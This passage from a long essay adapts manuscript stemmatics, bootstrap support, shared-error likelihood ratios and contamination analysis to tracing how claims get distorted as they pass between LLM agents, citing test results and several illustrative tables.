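Peter Buneman proved that a set of families in which no two cross corresponds to exactly one tree. When the texts have gaps, however, three incomplete families can be compatible in pairs and still not fit on one tree. The program checks for this, rules out any combination that fails, and solves the problem again.

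The method is exact, so no compatible set has more support than the one the program returns when it finishes. Jurczak's largest case, with 54 manuscripts and 1,425 candidate families, took seconds on an ordinary computer. But the best-supported set can still be wrong, and the way the method counts support has weaknesses that matter for agents.

A reading supports a family only if exactly the members of that family have it. If A, B and C had all inherited "all three sites" and one later agent had corrected it, the reading would no longer support ABC. The method also treats every claim as independent, so it would count the wrong cost and the wrong growth rate in the Boeing example as two pieces of evidence.

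The method also tends to add branches that never existed. Every family adds to the total, so the program keeps any family that doesn't cross another it has chosen, even if the evidence is weak. Suppose an orchestrator sends the same text to three agents and two of them happen to drop the same condition. The program will give those two a lost ancestor that the third doesn't share. Jurczak advises editors to accept a family only if it has more support than chance agreements would produce.

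### What supports each branch

Scholars often publish computed results without indicating how certain the results are. *The Computer Says "Maybe"* (Roos, 2022) looked at 13 papers on computer-assisted methods and found that only five gave any indication of certainty. Jurczak reports three numbers for every branch: its *support*, its *crossing weight* (the last column in the table above), and its *stability*.

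The program measures a family's stability with a procedure called the *bootstrap*. It makes a new collation by drawing places at random from the real one until the new one has as many places, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then builds a tree from the new collation and repeats the process, 200 times in Jurczak's tests. The family's stability is the share of those trees that contain it.

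A short calculation shows what the figure means. If k of n places support a family and nothing crosses it, the chance that at least one of the k turns up in a new collation is

1 − (1 − k/n)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᵏ

when n is large. That is about 63% for one place, 86% for two and 95% for three. A family with no rivals therefore needs about three independent places to reach a stability of 90%, which is Jurczak's threshold for a stable one. In the original table of five reports, which had only three rows with differences, the pair D and E would score about 70%.

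The bootstrap doesn't test whether the places are independent. If an auditor splits one rewritten sentence into three claims, a single change may produce a stability of 95%. The bootstrap also doesn't detect an extractor's consistent errors.

Jurczak applied the three measures to Pierluigi Licciardello's 2018 stemma of a text on the martyrdom of St Donatus of Arezzo. Here are five of its 12 families.

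| Family | Manuscripts | Support | Crossing weight | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 2 | 188 | 89 | 1.00 |
| μ | 13 | 8 | 502 | 0.91 |
| π | 2 | 14 | 149 | 0.54 |
| υ | 4 | 3 | 176 | 0.18 |
| ν | 29 | 0 | 805 | under 0.10 |

The pair λ is as secure as a family can be. As μ shows, a high crossing weight doesn't rule out a family, because the rival families may also conflict with one another. The weak score for υ depends on one manuscript, L5. Without it, the other three form a family in 99% of the bootstrap trees. The edition's notes also record six places where L5 lacks a reading that the others share. An editor can therefore recheck L5 instead of doubting the whole group.

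No reading is common to the 29 manuscripts of ν and absent from the rest. This is weaker evidence against ν than it may seem, since a change in any one of the 29 is enough to stop a reading from being common to them all. This is a serious limitation for an auditor, because a distortion that entered at an early hop may reach many reports, and the more reports there are, the more likely some later agent reworded or repaired it. The branches nearest the source document are therefore the hardest to confirm with this method.

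Jurczak found a similar pattern in older editions. In 14 texts from the *Monumenta Germaniae Historica*, a large series of late antique and medieval sources, the groups lower in the stemma usually had good support. The evidence printed in the editions supported the editor's division at the top in four texts, contradicted it in four and left it undecided in six. In Bédier's test case, the *Lai de l'Ombre*, the readings determined the groups but not the root.

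A contradiction with a published stemma can still be useful. Jurczak's analysis differed from Theodor Mommsen's 1882 stemma of the *Getica*, a history of the Goths, at two points, and a later editor with an additional manuscript had already changed the stemma in both places. The evidence is less clear elsewhere. Of the three texts in the series that have both a contradicted stemma and a later edition, new editors revised the top division of the stemma in two and kept it in one.

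### Tests on a text with a known history

To test whether any of these methods recovers the true tree, researchers need a text whose history they know. The most demanding of the usual test cases is Heinrichi, for which a team at the University of Helsinki had 17 volunteers use pencil and paper to copy an old Finnish poem about the killing of Bishop Henry. There are 67 copies, as Merivuori and Roos describe, but the programs receive only 37, some with passages removed. A few copies draw on more than one exemplar.

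The score compares the computed tree with the true one, three documents at a time. For documents X, Y and Z, the comparison is whether Z is fewer links from X or from Y. The computed tree gets a full point if it agrees with the true one, half a point if the distances are equal in one tree and unequal in the other, and nothing if it reverses the order. In the original tree above, for example, report D is four links from C and five from A. In the rival tree, it is four links from C but only three from A, so if the original is true, the rival gets no point. The final score is the percentage of available points. A graph with no links would get a little over 50%, so only scores above that are informative.

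Jurczak ran the main methods again on the same data.

| Method | Score on Heinrichi |
|---|---|
| Neighbour joining | 67.9 |
| Maximum parsimony | 81.7 |
| Bayesian (MrBayes) | 82.2 |
| RHM | 77.8 to 83.1 |
| Semstem | 81.1 to 83.9 |
| Jurczak's exact method | 79.1 to 82.3 |

Neighbour joining did clearly worse than the rest, whose scores overlap. The Bayesian figure is only a rough guide because the program had not settled on a stable answer. The exact method has a range of scores because 12 trees tied for the highest possible support. It was no more accurate than parsimony, and Jurczak notes that the two made largely the same errors. The exact method's advantage is that someone can trace every branch to particular readings.

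The exact trees that Jurczak examined for Donatus recovered 8 to 10 of the editor's 12 families. But the printed edition often cites manuscripts by family, so the coded table already contained part of the editor's grouping. When Jurczak did not expand those family labels into individual manuscripts, no method recovered more than two of the 12.

Even a high score on Heinrichi doesn't show that a method puts changes on the right branches, because the score counts links between documents and ignores both the readings and the direction of copying. Hoenen (2015), in *Lachmannian Archetype Reconstruction for Ancient Manuscript Corpora*, showed that a poor tree can still produce a mostly correct text. On the English *Parzival*, another text that volunteers copied, the computed tree scored 51.4%, about as well as a random guess. Hoenen then used this tree to reconstruct the original, giving each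 lost text the reading that most of its direct descendants had. The reconstruction got 96% of the words right, and 88% at the places where the copies differed. Taking the most common reading across all the copies, without any tree, did about equally well.

Parsimony can also misplace a loss when the tree is correct. In the calculation for the audit condition with p = 0.5, even if Z existed and the tree is correct, there is a one in five chance that the condition survived in Z and two later agents dropped it. Parsimony would still put a single loss between S and Z.

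Hoenen's test comes closer to what an auditor needs, but it covers only the text at the top of the tree, which the auditor often already has. A better test would use the intermediate texts. Developers could save every output of a pipeline, hide some of them, and count how often a method places each change on the correct branch. This would be far easier with agents than with volunteers copying by hand.

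### Language models as tree builders

An auditor could give the collation to a language model and ask for the tree. Jurczak tested this with 15 models, replacing the manuscripts' names with anonymous labels and asking each model three times for the families in each text.

Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 83.3 on Heinrichi, slightly above the best of the exact trees. Three more runs lowered its average to 82.5, with individual scores from 77.3 to 84.3. The next best were GPT-6.1 Sol at 72.0 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 68.0. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 52.0, barely above the score for an empty graph, and four models never returned a usable tree for Heinrichi. On Donatus, Claude Fable 5.2 recovered eight or nine of the editor's 12 families.

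Fable's result may partly reflect memory, because the Helsinki team published the true tree years ago. Jurczak acknowledges that a model could recognise the text from its readings despite the anonymous labels. A test on a newly made set of copies would rule this out, but Jurczak didn't run one.

The models' reasons were much less reliable than Fable's trees. As evidence, eight models made a total of 306 claims that a program could check, such as that certain manuscripts share a reading.

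| Result of the check | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True of every witness named | 192 | 63% |
| True of only some of them | 92 | 30% |
| True of none of them | 16 | 5% |
| Wrong in some other way | 6 | 2% |

Even a true claim may prove nothing, because witnesses outside the family may have the same reading. Just 125 of the 306 claims (41%) were about a reading that only the named witnesses shared. Fable made 34 claims, of which 25 were true but only five were distinctive in this way. Grok 4.7 made 31 claims, of which 28 were both true and distinctive, yet its trees averaged only 57.7.

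This is a problem for anyone who has to justify blaming a particular agent, because a correct branch supported by false evidence won't hold up if the team that built the agent challenges it. Jurczak suggests combining the two approaches by having a model propose families, then using the exact method to check which of them are compatible and count the readings that support each one.

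## When agents make the same error independently

A tree based on shared errors is reliable only if few of them are coincident errors, meaning ones that copyists made independently. Some passages are prone to such errors, for example where the rare word "mimum" appears in Seneca's satire. Eye-skip can also produce the same gap twice, because the repeated words that misled one copyist can mislead another. Such a gap is therefore fairly weak evidence that two manuscripts are related, even where it shows clearly which version came first.

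Editors give little or no weight to changes that scribes could easily make independently. They mostly disregard spelling, word order and swaps between common synonyms, and rely on joining errors. Roelli calls these the field's strongest tool but admits that editors often find them hard to identify. Editors develop a sense of which changes are easy by working with a text for a long time. They cannot test that sense directly, because they cannot have the scribe copy the page again.

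### Copyists with the same habits

Medieval copyists differed in training, dialect and eyesight, but two agents in a pipeline may run on the same model with nearly the same instructions. If an orchestrator sends the pilot report to both, the same copyist has in effect copied the same page twice. Attractors make the two agents' versions even more alike.

Agents also seem to make most of their changes early, when they are still working from identical text. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) passed claims through five stages, all run by the same model, and repeated this with five models. The share of outputs still equivalent to the original claim was 74.7% after the first stage and 62.7% after the fifth, so about two thirds of the loss occurred at the first stage.

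### What one shared error is worth

Let r be the chance that a hop produces one exact change, such as "47%" for "4.7%". By the same reasoning as for the lost report Z, two outputs share the change with probability r + (1 − r)r² if they come from a common intermediate text, and r² if each agent worked directly from the source document. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

1/r + 1 − r

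This ratio is how many times more probable the shared error is if the two outputs had a common intermediate than if they didn't. For a rare change, with r = 0.01, it is about 101. The first summaries in the simulated company dropped the finance manager's doubt at a rate of 0.938. If r for a lost hedge is that high, the ratio is about 1.13.

An auditor might initially put the odds of a common intermediate at 1 to 10. One shared rare error would raise them to about 10 to 1 in favour, while one shared lost hedge would raise them only to about 1 to 9.

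A surviving hedge is more informative. If at least one of the two outputs still has it, the ratio is 1 − r, or 0.062, which gives odds of about 16 to 1 against a common intermediate. An extra hop would probably have removed the hedge before either agent saw it.

Measured rates vary too much to use a single value of r. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested whether a requirement that should stop an action, such as an approval still needed before a document is sent, survives a handoff between agents. One agent correctly identified the problem, and a note then passed it to the agent that would act. A light summary weakened or lost the requirement in 25% of 48 cases, and what the paper calls a normal handoff did so in all 48. In the paper's illustration, the approval still appears in the note, but as a formality.

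How often a rewrite changes the certainty of a claim also depends on the task and the model. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences and checked whether the expressed certainty changed. GPT-5.4 nano changed it in 12.5% of the radiology findings it simplified for patients, while a Gemini 3.1 model changed it in 75.3% of the scientific findings it rewrote as news.

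| Change | r | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A rare wrong number (invented rate) | 0.01 | 101 |
| Certainty changed in a simplified radiology finding | 0.125 | 8.9 |
| Requirement weakened in a light summary | 0.25 | 4.8 |
| Certainty changed in a news version | 0.753 | 1.6 |
| Hedge lost in the summary of a sales meeting | 0.938 | 1.13 |
| Requirement weakened in a normal handoff | 1.00 | 1.00 |

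The rates from Sun and colleagues and from Belem and colleagues cover groups of changes, such as any shift in certainty, up or down. Two agents can both shift the certainty, or both get a number wrong, without writing the same thing, so r for one exact change is lower than in the table and the ratio is higher. Omissions are different, because two agents that leave out the same condition make the same change.

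### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that independent outputs are one hop from the source and that outputs sharing an intermediate are two hops away. If each independent output had passed through its own intermediate, all the outputs in the comparison would be two hops away. For r = 0.01, the ratio would then be about 25 instead of 101, and a surviving hedge would hardly count as evidence against a common intermediate. An auditor who knows how many hops the outputs took should use the version of the formula that matches.

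It also assumes that agents pass on inherited changes intact. This is reasonable for plain facts, which the agents in *Faithful, Not Corrective* relayed almost without loss. If each agent kept an inherited error only 90% of the time, the ratio for a rare error would still be about 82.

The assumption holds less well for judgments. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), three agents in turn judged the same official evidence, and only the first also saw comments that could sway its judgment. The comments shifted the first agent's judgment by 0.171, the second's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078, less than half of the first shift.

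The formula also assumes that r is the same at every hop and that no agent took the error from one of several texts it read.

An average can hide large differences between passages. Suppose agents get 1% of all figures wrong in some particular way. If every figure carries a 1% risk, a shared error has a ratio of about 101. But if agents always misread one badly formatted figure in a hundred and never misread the others, any two agents that read the bad figure will share the error, and the ratio is 1. The auditor therefore needs the value of r for the passage in question.

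Several shared errors are stronger evidence than one, and if they are independent, the auditor can multiply their ratios. Two rare errors with ratios of 101 each would give about 10,200. But the errors in the Boeing example aren't independent. An agent that has the wrong cost will almost certainly have the wrong growth rate too, so the second error adds almost no evidence and the combined ratio stays near 101.

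Weak evidence is easy to inflate in the same way. A single instruction to be concise could have removed all 39 lost hedges from both reports, but multiplying their ratios would give more than 101, as if together they were as strong a piece of evidence as one rare error.

### Running the hop again

An auditor, unlike an editor of manuscripts, can run the same hop many times and count how often each change appears. The auditor gives the same model the same text, instruction and settings in a fresh session each time, then codes every output with the questions used for the surviving reports. If a change appears in k of N runs, the estimate of r is k/N.

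Even if a change never appears in N runs, we can estimate an upper limit on r, its chance of appearing in a single run. The chance that it appears in none of them is (1 − r)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/N. After 100 runs without the change, r is probably below 0.03, so the ratio is probably at least 34. Establishing a ratio of about 101 takes around 300 runs without the change.

Here are invented counts of what 200 reruns of a hop from the source might show for the five pilot reports. Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so the logarithm is a convenient weight.

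| Shared change | Runs with the change | Estimated r | Ratio | Weight (log₁₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit condition missing | 120 | 0.60 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| "All three sites" | 4 | 0.02 | 51 | 1.7 |
| "47%" | 0 | below 0.015 | over 67 | over 1.8 |

A plain count would give all three changes the same weight. With these weights, the evidence for the lost report Z, which depends on the missing condition, almost disappears, while the evidence for X and Y remains strong. An auditor could replace the number of supporting readings in Jurczak's method with these weights, or put the estimates of r directly into a likelihood model.

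Reruns can also show whether a model makes the same mistake each time. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) ran two models, LLaDA and Dream, three times on questions that both had answered with false claims. On 69.8% of the questions, LLaDA mostly repeated a single wrong answer, while Dream did so on 19.1%. A shared error is therefore much weaker evidence of copying between two agents that run on LLaDA than between two that run on Dream. In one group of 181 questions, LLaDA repeated itself word for word on 33.7% and in different words on 63.0%, so an auditor who matched only exact wording would have missed most of the repetition.

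If the original passage is gone, the auditor has to rerun the hop on similar passages, and should use many different ones rather than rerun a few many times. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) tested whether a model that compresses notes keeps a claim's uncertainty better when the note states it in a labelled field than in brackets. On ten claims about office work, the difference was 3.7 percentage points for each of two Claude models and could have been due to chance. On 60 claims of seven kinds, it was over 15 points for both. Kwon ran each of the 60 claims six times per model but counted each claim as one observation, because runs of the same wording aren't independent.

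Scoring errors can also bias r. Kwon's software at first couldn't read verdicts that listed two signs of uncertainty, so it recorded some of the clearest survivals as losses.

Even careful reruns can mislead if the hop has changed. The provider may have replaced the model behind the same name. The original agent may have had instructions, stored memories or earlier messages that the auditor lacks. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, more of the shift in judgment persisted when every agent could see the comments, so a rerun without them would have underestimated it. A search today may also return different pages. If the log contains the original search results, the auditor can supply those instead of searching again.

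At temperature zero, 200 runs may produce nearly identical texts, which reveal little about how the agent would treat a slightly different input. To get more variety, the auditor could change details of the input that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the paragraphs. Raising the temperature instead would change r, since Belem and colleagues found that models distorted certainty more often when they always chose the most probable next word.

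### When different models go wrong together

Different models are more alike than different people, so agents can make the same error independently even when each runs on a different model, though this should happen less often than when they all share one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters.

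Two models share an error when they go wrong in the same place and put the same thing there. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

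Random choice may be too low a baseline for how often two models give the same wrong answer, because some models favour an option for its position in the list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a baseline that accounts for each model's tendencies, but one of its comparisons between GPT-4.1 and Claude had only 12 questions that both got wrong, too few for a significant result.

Models often make the same error because a particular wrong answer is attractive. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six questions, from a set of 198 in science, on which four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer. Two were not real shared errors. In one of the other four, all the models gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram. Two agents that convert units in a report could easily make this kind of mistake independently.

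The overlap also depends on the kind of error. When models write code in Rust, they sometimes refer to components that don't exist. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that 55% of the false module names came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other inventions. This task is closer to free writing than a multiple-choice test is, since the models had no list of wrong answers to choose from.

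Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim. If they do so at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the probability if the errors were independent, and the second is the increase due to correlation. The written verdicts of 15 models had an average correlation of 0.25. If copying errors with r = 0.01 were equally correlated, the chance that both agents made one would be 0.01² + 0.25 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.0026. This is 26 times the chance for independent errors, and it would reduce the likelihood ratio from about 101 to less than 5.

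Choosing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It depends on each model's error rate as well as the correlation, so using a less accurate model from another family can cancel the benefit of a lower correlation.

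The strength of the evidence doesn't grow in proportion to the number of models either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models together carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that, on open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs predicted. If agents on five different models report the same wrong figure, that may therefore be much weaker evidence of copying than it seems.

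Failures common to every model can still be rare. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested eight model settings on 2,925 questions. It found 1,489 questions that at least one setting got wrong, but only ten that all eight got wrong. All of these tests asked models to answer questions or judge claims. An agent passing on a memo has the correct figure in front of it, so it should err less often, and its errors may be less correlated.

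### Family trees of the models

If related models share more errors, it helps to know which models are related. Developers don't always disclose this, so researchers have tried to infer it from what the models write. The forerunner is PhyloLM, which Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted from population genetics. A model takes the place of a population, a prompt the place of a gene, and the next word or part of a word the place of a variant of that gene. They recommend having each model continue 128 short fragments 32 times each. The similarity of two models is

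S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

where P₁(a|g) is how often the first model continues prompt g with a, and the sums run over all prompts and continuations. The distance is −log S, and neighbour joining turns the distances into an unrooted tree. For five models of the Mistral family, the tree had the same branching as their known history.

When two models divide words into pieces differently, PhyloLM compares only the first four characters of their continuations. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, use whole answers instead. They give each model 600 prompts, convert the answers into embeddings, join these end to end and compress the result into a short list of numbers, the model's "DNA". By their definition, the distance between two models' DNA must stay within fixed multiples of the difference in their behaviour:

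c₁ × d(f₁, f₂) ≤ |τ₁ − τ₂| ≤ c₂ × d(f₁, f₂)

Here, d is the difference in behaviour between models f₁ and f₂, τ₁ and τ₂ are their DNA, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A model therefore keeps nearly the same DNA if further training changes its behaviour only slightly. Wu and colleagues used the method to draw a tree of 305 models.

*Stemma* applies the critics' rule against relying on easy errors by selecting questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in a way that unrelated models seldom do. In one example, a model derived from Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as the original on 32 of 40 random questions, and an unrelated model did so on 21. On 40 selected questions, the derived model matched the original on 39 and the unrelated model on 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the method detected 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones.

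None of these methods shows which text an agent copied, but a model's family may help predict which agents will make the same errors. In *HalluScore* (2026), pairs of models from the same family overlapped by 66 to 70% in the questions they answered with false claims. Kim and colleagues found that, in their largest set of models, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by about 8.

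These effects are small compared with the average agreement of 42%. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when the models came from different companies. An auditor therefore can't assume that models far apart in a family tree err independently. *Stemma*'s score is especially unsuitable for judging independence, since it leaves out the easy errors that unrelated models share. PhyloLM and LLM DNA don't filter their prompts in this way, so their distances might predict coincident errors better. An auditor could test this with reruns, by giving the same memo to many pairs of models and checking whether closer pairs more often make the same change.

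## When an agent draws on several sources

Two reports can share an error because two agents made it independently or because both reports descend from a text that already had it. An agent may also have taken the error from a second report that it read alongside its main source. This kind of mixing, called contamination, breaks the assumption that each text was copied from a single exemplar. In Roelli's handbook, Tuomas Heikkilä points out that copyists who mixed sources were usually trying to improve the text. He cites an estimate that about 19% of the manuscripts of Dante's *Commedia* mix exemplars, and suspects that the true share is higher. In agent pipelines, mixing is often intended, since an orchestrator's job is to combine other agents' reports.

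### How texts mix

| What the copyist did | What an agent does | What a collation shows |
|---|---|---|
| Compared two exemplars while copying | Merges reports, answers from several retrieved passages, or revises an answer after reading the other agents' answers in a debate | Readings from both sources throughout the text |
| Changed exemplar partway through | Writes each part of a long report from a different file | Different relatives in different parts |
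| Corrected a finished copy against another | Reviews a draft against the source document | Some inherited errors gone, others still there |
| Wrote a familiar passage from memory | Adds something the model learned in training | Readings that no surviving source contains |

Under the *pecia* system at medieval universities, copyists worked from exemplars that had been split into separate gatherings, so one copy could easily combine several exemplars. Similarly, retrieval systems usually store documents in short pieces and give an agent the pieces closest to its question, whichever documents they come from.

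Shared memory and debate add a further complication, because two agents can read each other's output. Heikkilä describes such circular contamination among manuscripts as possible at least in principle. In a debate it happens by the second round. An auditor can treat every saved version as a separate witness, so that no text is its own ancestor. One agent's second answer then descends from the other agents' first answers.

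Memory is the hardest source to trace. A medieval copyist who knew the psalms by heart might write the familiar wording instead of what was on the page. A language model has learned from far more text than any copyist could remember, and what it learned is spread across the numbers that make up the model, so there is no document to collate. If an agent adds that the pilot scheme began in 2021, and nothing it read for the task gave a date, even a complete set of saved messages won't contain the source of that date. Two agents on the same model could add the same date, and their reports would then seem to share a lost source.

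Recalled knowledge can also override what an agent reads. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed language models short news reports and asked whether the claims in them were true. When three identical reports supported a claim, the model phi4 accepted 90% of false claims about invented people but only 24% of false claims that contradicted well-known facts. It also accepted only 20% of legitimate updates to well-known facts. An agent could therefore change an accurate report to match outdated knowledge.

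### A sixth text that changes the answer

In the example of the five pilot reports, C came only from the lost report X. Suppose instead that the agent that wrote C read both X and E, took "all three sites" from X, and followed E in leaving out the audit condition.

| | S | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | 4.7% | 47% | 47% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Sites | two of three | all three | all three | all three | two of three | two of three |
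| Condition | subject to audit | subject to audit | subject to audit | none | none | none |

The errors now suggest two families, ABC and CDE, which cross. C belongs to both, A and B only to ABC, D and E only to CDE, and S to neither, so no tree can contain both families.

Two groupings conflict only if all four of these combinations occur, and S is the only text that belongs to neither family. Without S, the conflict disappears, and a tree-building program would detect no problem because the five reports fit a tree perfectly, with one change for each row. That tree has the same shape as the original, with A and B paired, D and E paired, and C in between.

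The tree would still mislead the auditor, because no position of the root gives a starting text with all three of S's readings. If the root lies between C and the pair A and B, the starting text must have had "all three sites". If it lies between C and the pair D and E, the starting text had no audit condition, and some later agent must have invented one. Either way, the auditor would attribute a change to an agent that had preserved S's reading.

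Having S reveals the conflict but doesn't explain it, since C's agent could have dropped the condition without ever seeing E. Let r be the chance that it would drop the condition anyway, and q the chance that it follows E where E and X differ. The missing condition is then more probable if the agent read E by a factor of

(q + (1 − q)r) / r

With q = 0.5 and the invented rerun rate of r = 0.60 for a lost audit condition, the factor is about 1.3, so the crossing families are only very weak evidence of mixing. If C and E instead shared a rare wrong number, with r = 0.01, the factor would be about 50.

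### What tree programs do with a mixed text

A program that can only return trees must leave out one of the crossing families. Jurczak's exact method keeps the best-supported set of compatible families. *Testing stemmata against the evidence* acknowledges that contamination therefore shows only as families that drop out. In the example, ABC and CDE have one supporting row each, so the choice between them would be arbitrary.

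With more data, a mixed text may be detectable because it has two nearly equal sets of relatives. Jurczak built a stemma for a Latin prologue to the passion of St Lawrence, which survives in seven copies. The copy in Rome, R, paired with one manuscript, B, in 42% of the bootstrap trees and with another, P, in 45%. Removing either P or R ended the conflict. An earlier hand-drawn stemma explains R's agreements with P as corrections from a second exemplar. Removing texts one at a time gives an auditor a list of candidates but doesn't identify the mixed text. In the pilot reports, removing either C or S ends the conflict.

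Mixing sources can even make a copy look like the ancestor of the manuscript it was copied from. In an example by the classicist Martin West, which Heikkilä retells, a copyist works from manuscript B but restores some readings from an older copy that is now lost. The new manuscript lacks some of the errors that B shares with its relatives, so a critic would place it above B in the family tree. A reviewing agent produces the same pattern when it revises a draft and restores a lost hedge from the source document. Auditors have an advantage over textual critics here, because a reliable timestamp would show that the draft came first.

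*From a Computer-Assisted Stemma to a Phylogenetic Tree* (Moors and McCollum, 2025) tests both traditional and newer methods on a real tradition with a reputation for mixing. The *Martijn Trilogy*, a Dutch poem of 1,820 verses by the thirteenth-century author Jacob van Maerlant, survives in 18 witnesses. Its editors, Verdam and Leendertz, knew ten of them in 1918, drew a stemma with three main branches, and concluded that many of the later copyists had followed several exemplars.

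Moors and McCollum began with a program that applies the rule of shared errors, and gave it 116 places that the 1918 editors had considered important. For the ten old witnesses, it produced a usable stemma only when its conflict threshold was set very low, and that stemma had two main branches instead of three. With the new witnesses added, it failed at every setting they tried. Expanding the collation to 435 places made things worse because the additional places brought more contradictions, and more evidence doesn't help a program that can only draw trees if the contradictions come from mixing.

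They then used Bayesian analysis, sampling 100 million trees in each of four runs. The results broadly agreed with the 1918 stemma about the poem's early history, even in runs that ignored the editors' judgments about which readings were original. But a Bayesian program returns trees no matter how contradictory the data are, so these results don't show that the tradition was a tree. The program they used, BEAST 2, could not model mixing as they configured it, so a mixed manuscript could appear only as one whose position varied across the sampled trees.

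Three nearly complete manuscripts moved in this way. One of them, B, sometimes appeared beside the early manuscript C and sometimes at the start of the later tradition, and Moors and McCollum suggest that it combines the two. Fragments also moved, but probably because so little of them survives; one has text at only about 5% of the places. For an auditor, then, a report's shifting position is a sign of mixed sources mainly when the report is long enough that its position would otherwise be stable.

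The runs also implied that an average copyist changed 25 to 70% of the variable places, which Moors and McCollum find suspiciously high. They suspect the cause is their assumptions about how often manuscripts were copied and lost, along with the rule that every ancestor has exactly two descendants. Mixing might also contribute, since a tree counts a borrowed reading as a new change.

Tests on texts with known histories confirm that mixing does more damage than missing copies. Heikkilä and Teemu Roos compared some twenty computer methods on three traditions that volunteers had copied by hand. Every method did best on the tradition with no mixing, although 24% of its copies were missing, and worst on the tradition with the most mixing. In the third, where only one of 14 copies was mixed, the most successful methods recovered the general structure but misplaced that copy.

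### Separate trees for separate passages

A change of exemplar partway through is the easiest kind of mixing to find, because each part of the text still has a single parent. A fifteenth-century manuscript of the life and miracles of St Symeon of Trier changes handwriting between two leaves, just after a sentence marking the end of the life. Heikkilä built one tree from the text before the change and another from the text after it, and the manuscript's position was clearly different in the second tree.

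If nobody knows where the change happened, a program can compare two texts and try every possible cut. Suppose two long reports differ at 2 of the first 20 places and 12 of the last 20. If they were equally close throughout, one would expect 7 differences and 13 agreements in each half. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

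χ² = 2 × (5² / 7) + 2 × (5² / 13) ≈ 11.0

The *maximum chi-squared method* calculates this for every cut and picks the highest value. Because that value is the highest of many, an ordinary significance threshold would be too lenient. Heather Windram, Christopher Howe and Matthew Spencer borrowed the method from molecular biology, where it detects recombined DNA. In two manuscripts of the *Dyūtaparvan*, a book of the Sanskrit epic *Mahābhārata*, the highest value came at character 3,735.

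This could work for a long agent report whose chapters come from different files. It needs many differences on either side of the cut, which a short memo won't have. Agents reorder material, so the auditor should sort the claims by topic or by their order in the source document before looking for a cut. If the agent merged its sources sentence by sentence, there will be no single cut to find.

### Networks that show conflict

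A *split network* shows the conflict instead of forcing the data onto a tree. Each division of the texts into two groups becomes a set of parallel lines, and two conflicting divisions form a box. NeighborNet, a common program for making these networks, works from a table of distances. Here is the box for the pilot reports, leaving out the saving.

```
A, B ───── C
  │        │
  │        │
  S ───── D, E
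```

The vertical lines separate reports with "all three sites" from those with "two of three", and the horizontal lines separate reports with the audit condition from those without it.

The box shows the conflict, but its corners aren't ancestors and its lines have no direction. It would look the same if C had dropped the condition by coincidence. Its shape also doesn't identify C as the mixed text, since each corner shares one reading with each of its neighbours. The auditor has to supply the fact that S came first.

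NeighborNet can still preserve groupings that a tree would lose. For the 54 manuscripts of the St Donatus text, Jurczak found 10 of the editor's 12 families among the network's divisions, but only eight remained after a simple procedure reduced the network to a tree. Drawing a network early on is therefore a sensible way to see which texts need a closer look.

### Tracing ancestors reading by reading

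The Greek New Testament survives in thousands of manuscripts and is probably the most thoroughly mixed tradition. Its editors in Münster developed the Coherence-Based Genealogical Method (CBGM), which allows a text to have several ancestors. It compares the texts themselves without reconstructing lost copies. The pilot reports can illustrate the steps if we imagine that X survived.

The editors first calculate how often each pair of texts agrees. C agrees with X in two rows out of three, and with E also in two. The editors then draw a small stemma for each place, showing which reading gave rise to which. Here "two of three" became "all three", and "subject to audit" disappeared.

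Next, for each pair of texts, they count how often each text has the earlier reading where the two differ. The one with more earlier readings is a potential ancestor of the other. X differs from C only in the audit condition, and E differs from C only in the number of sites. C has the later reading in both places, so X and E are both potential ancestors of C.

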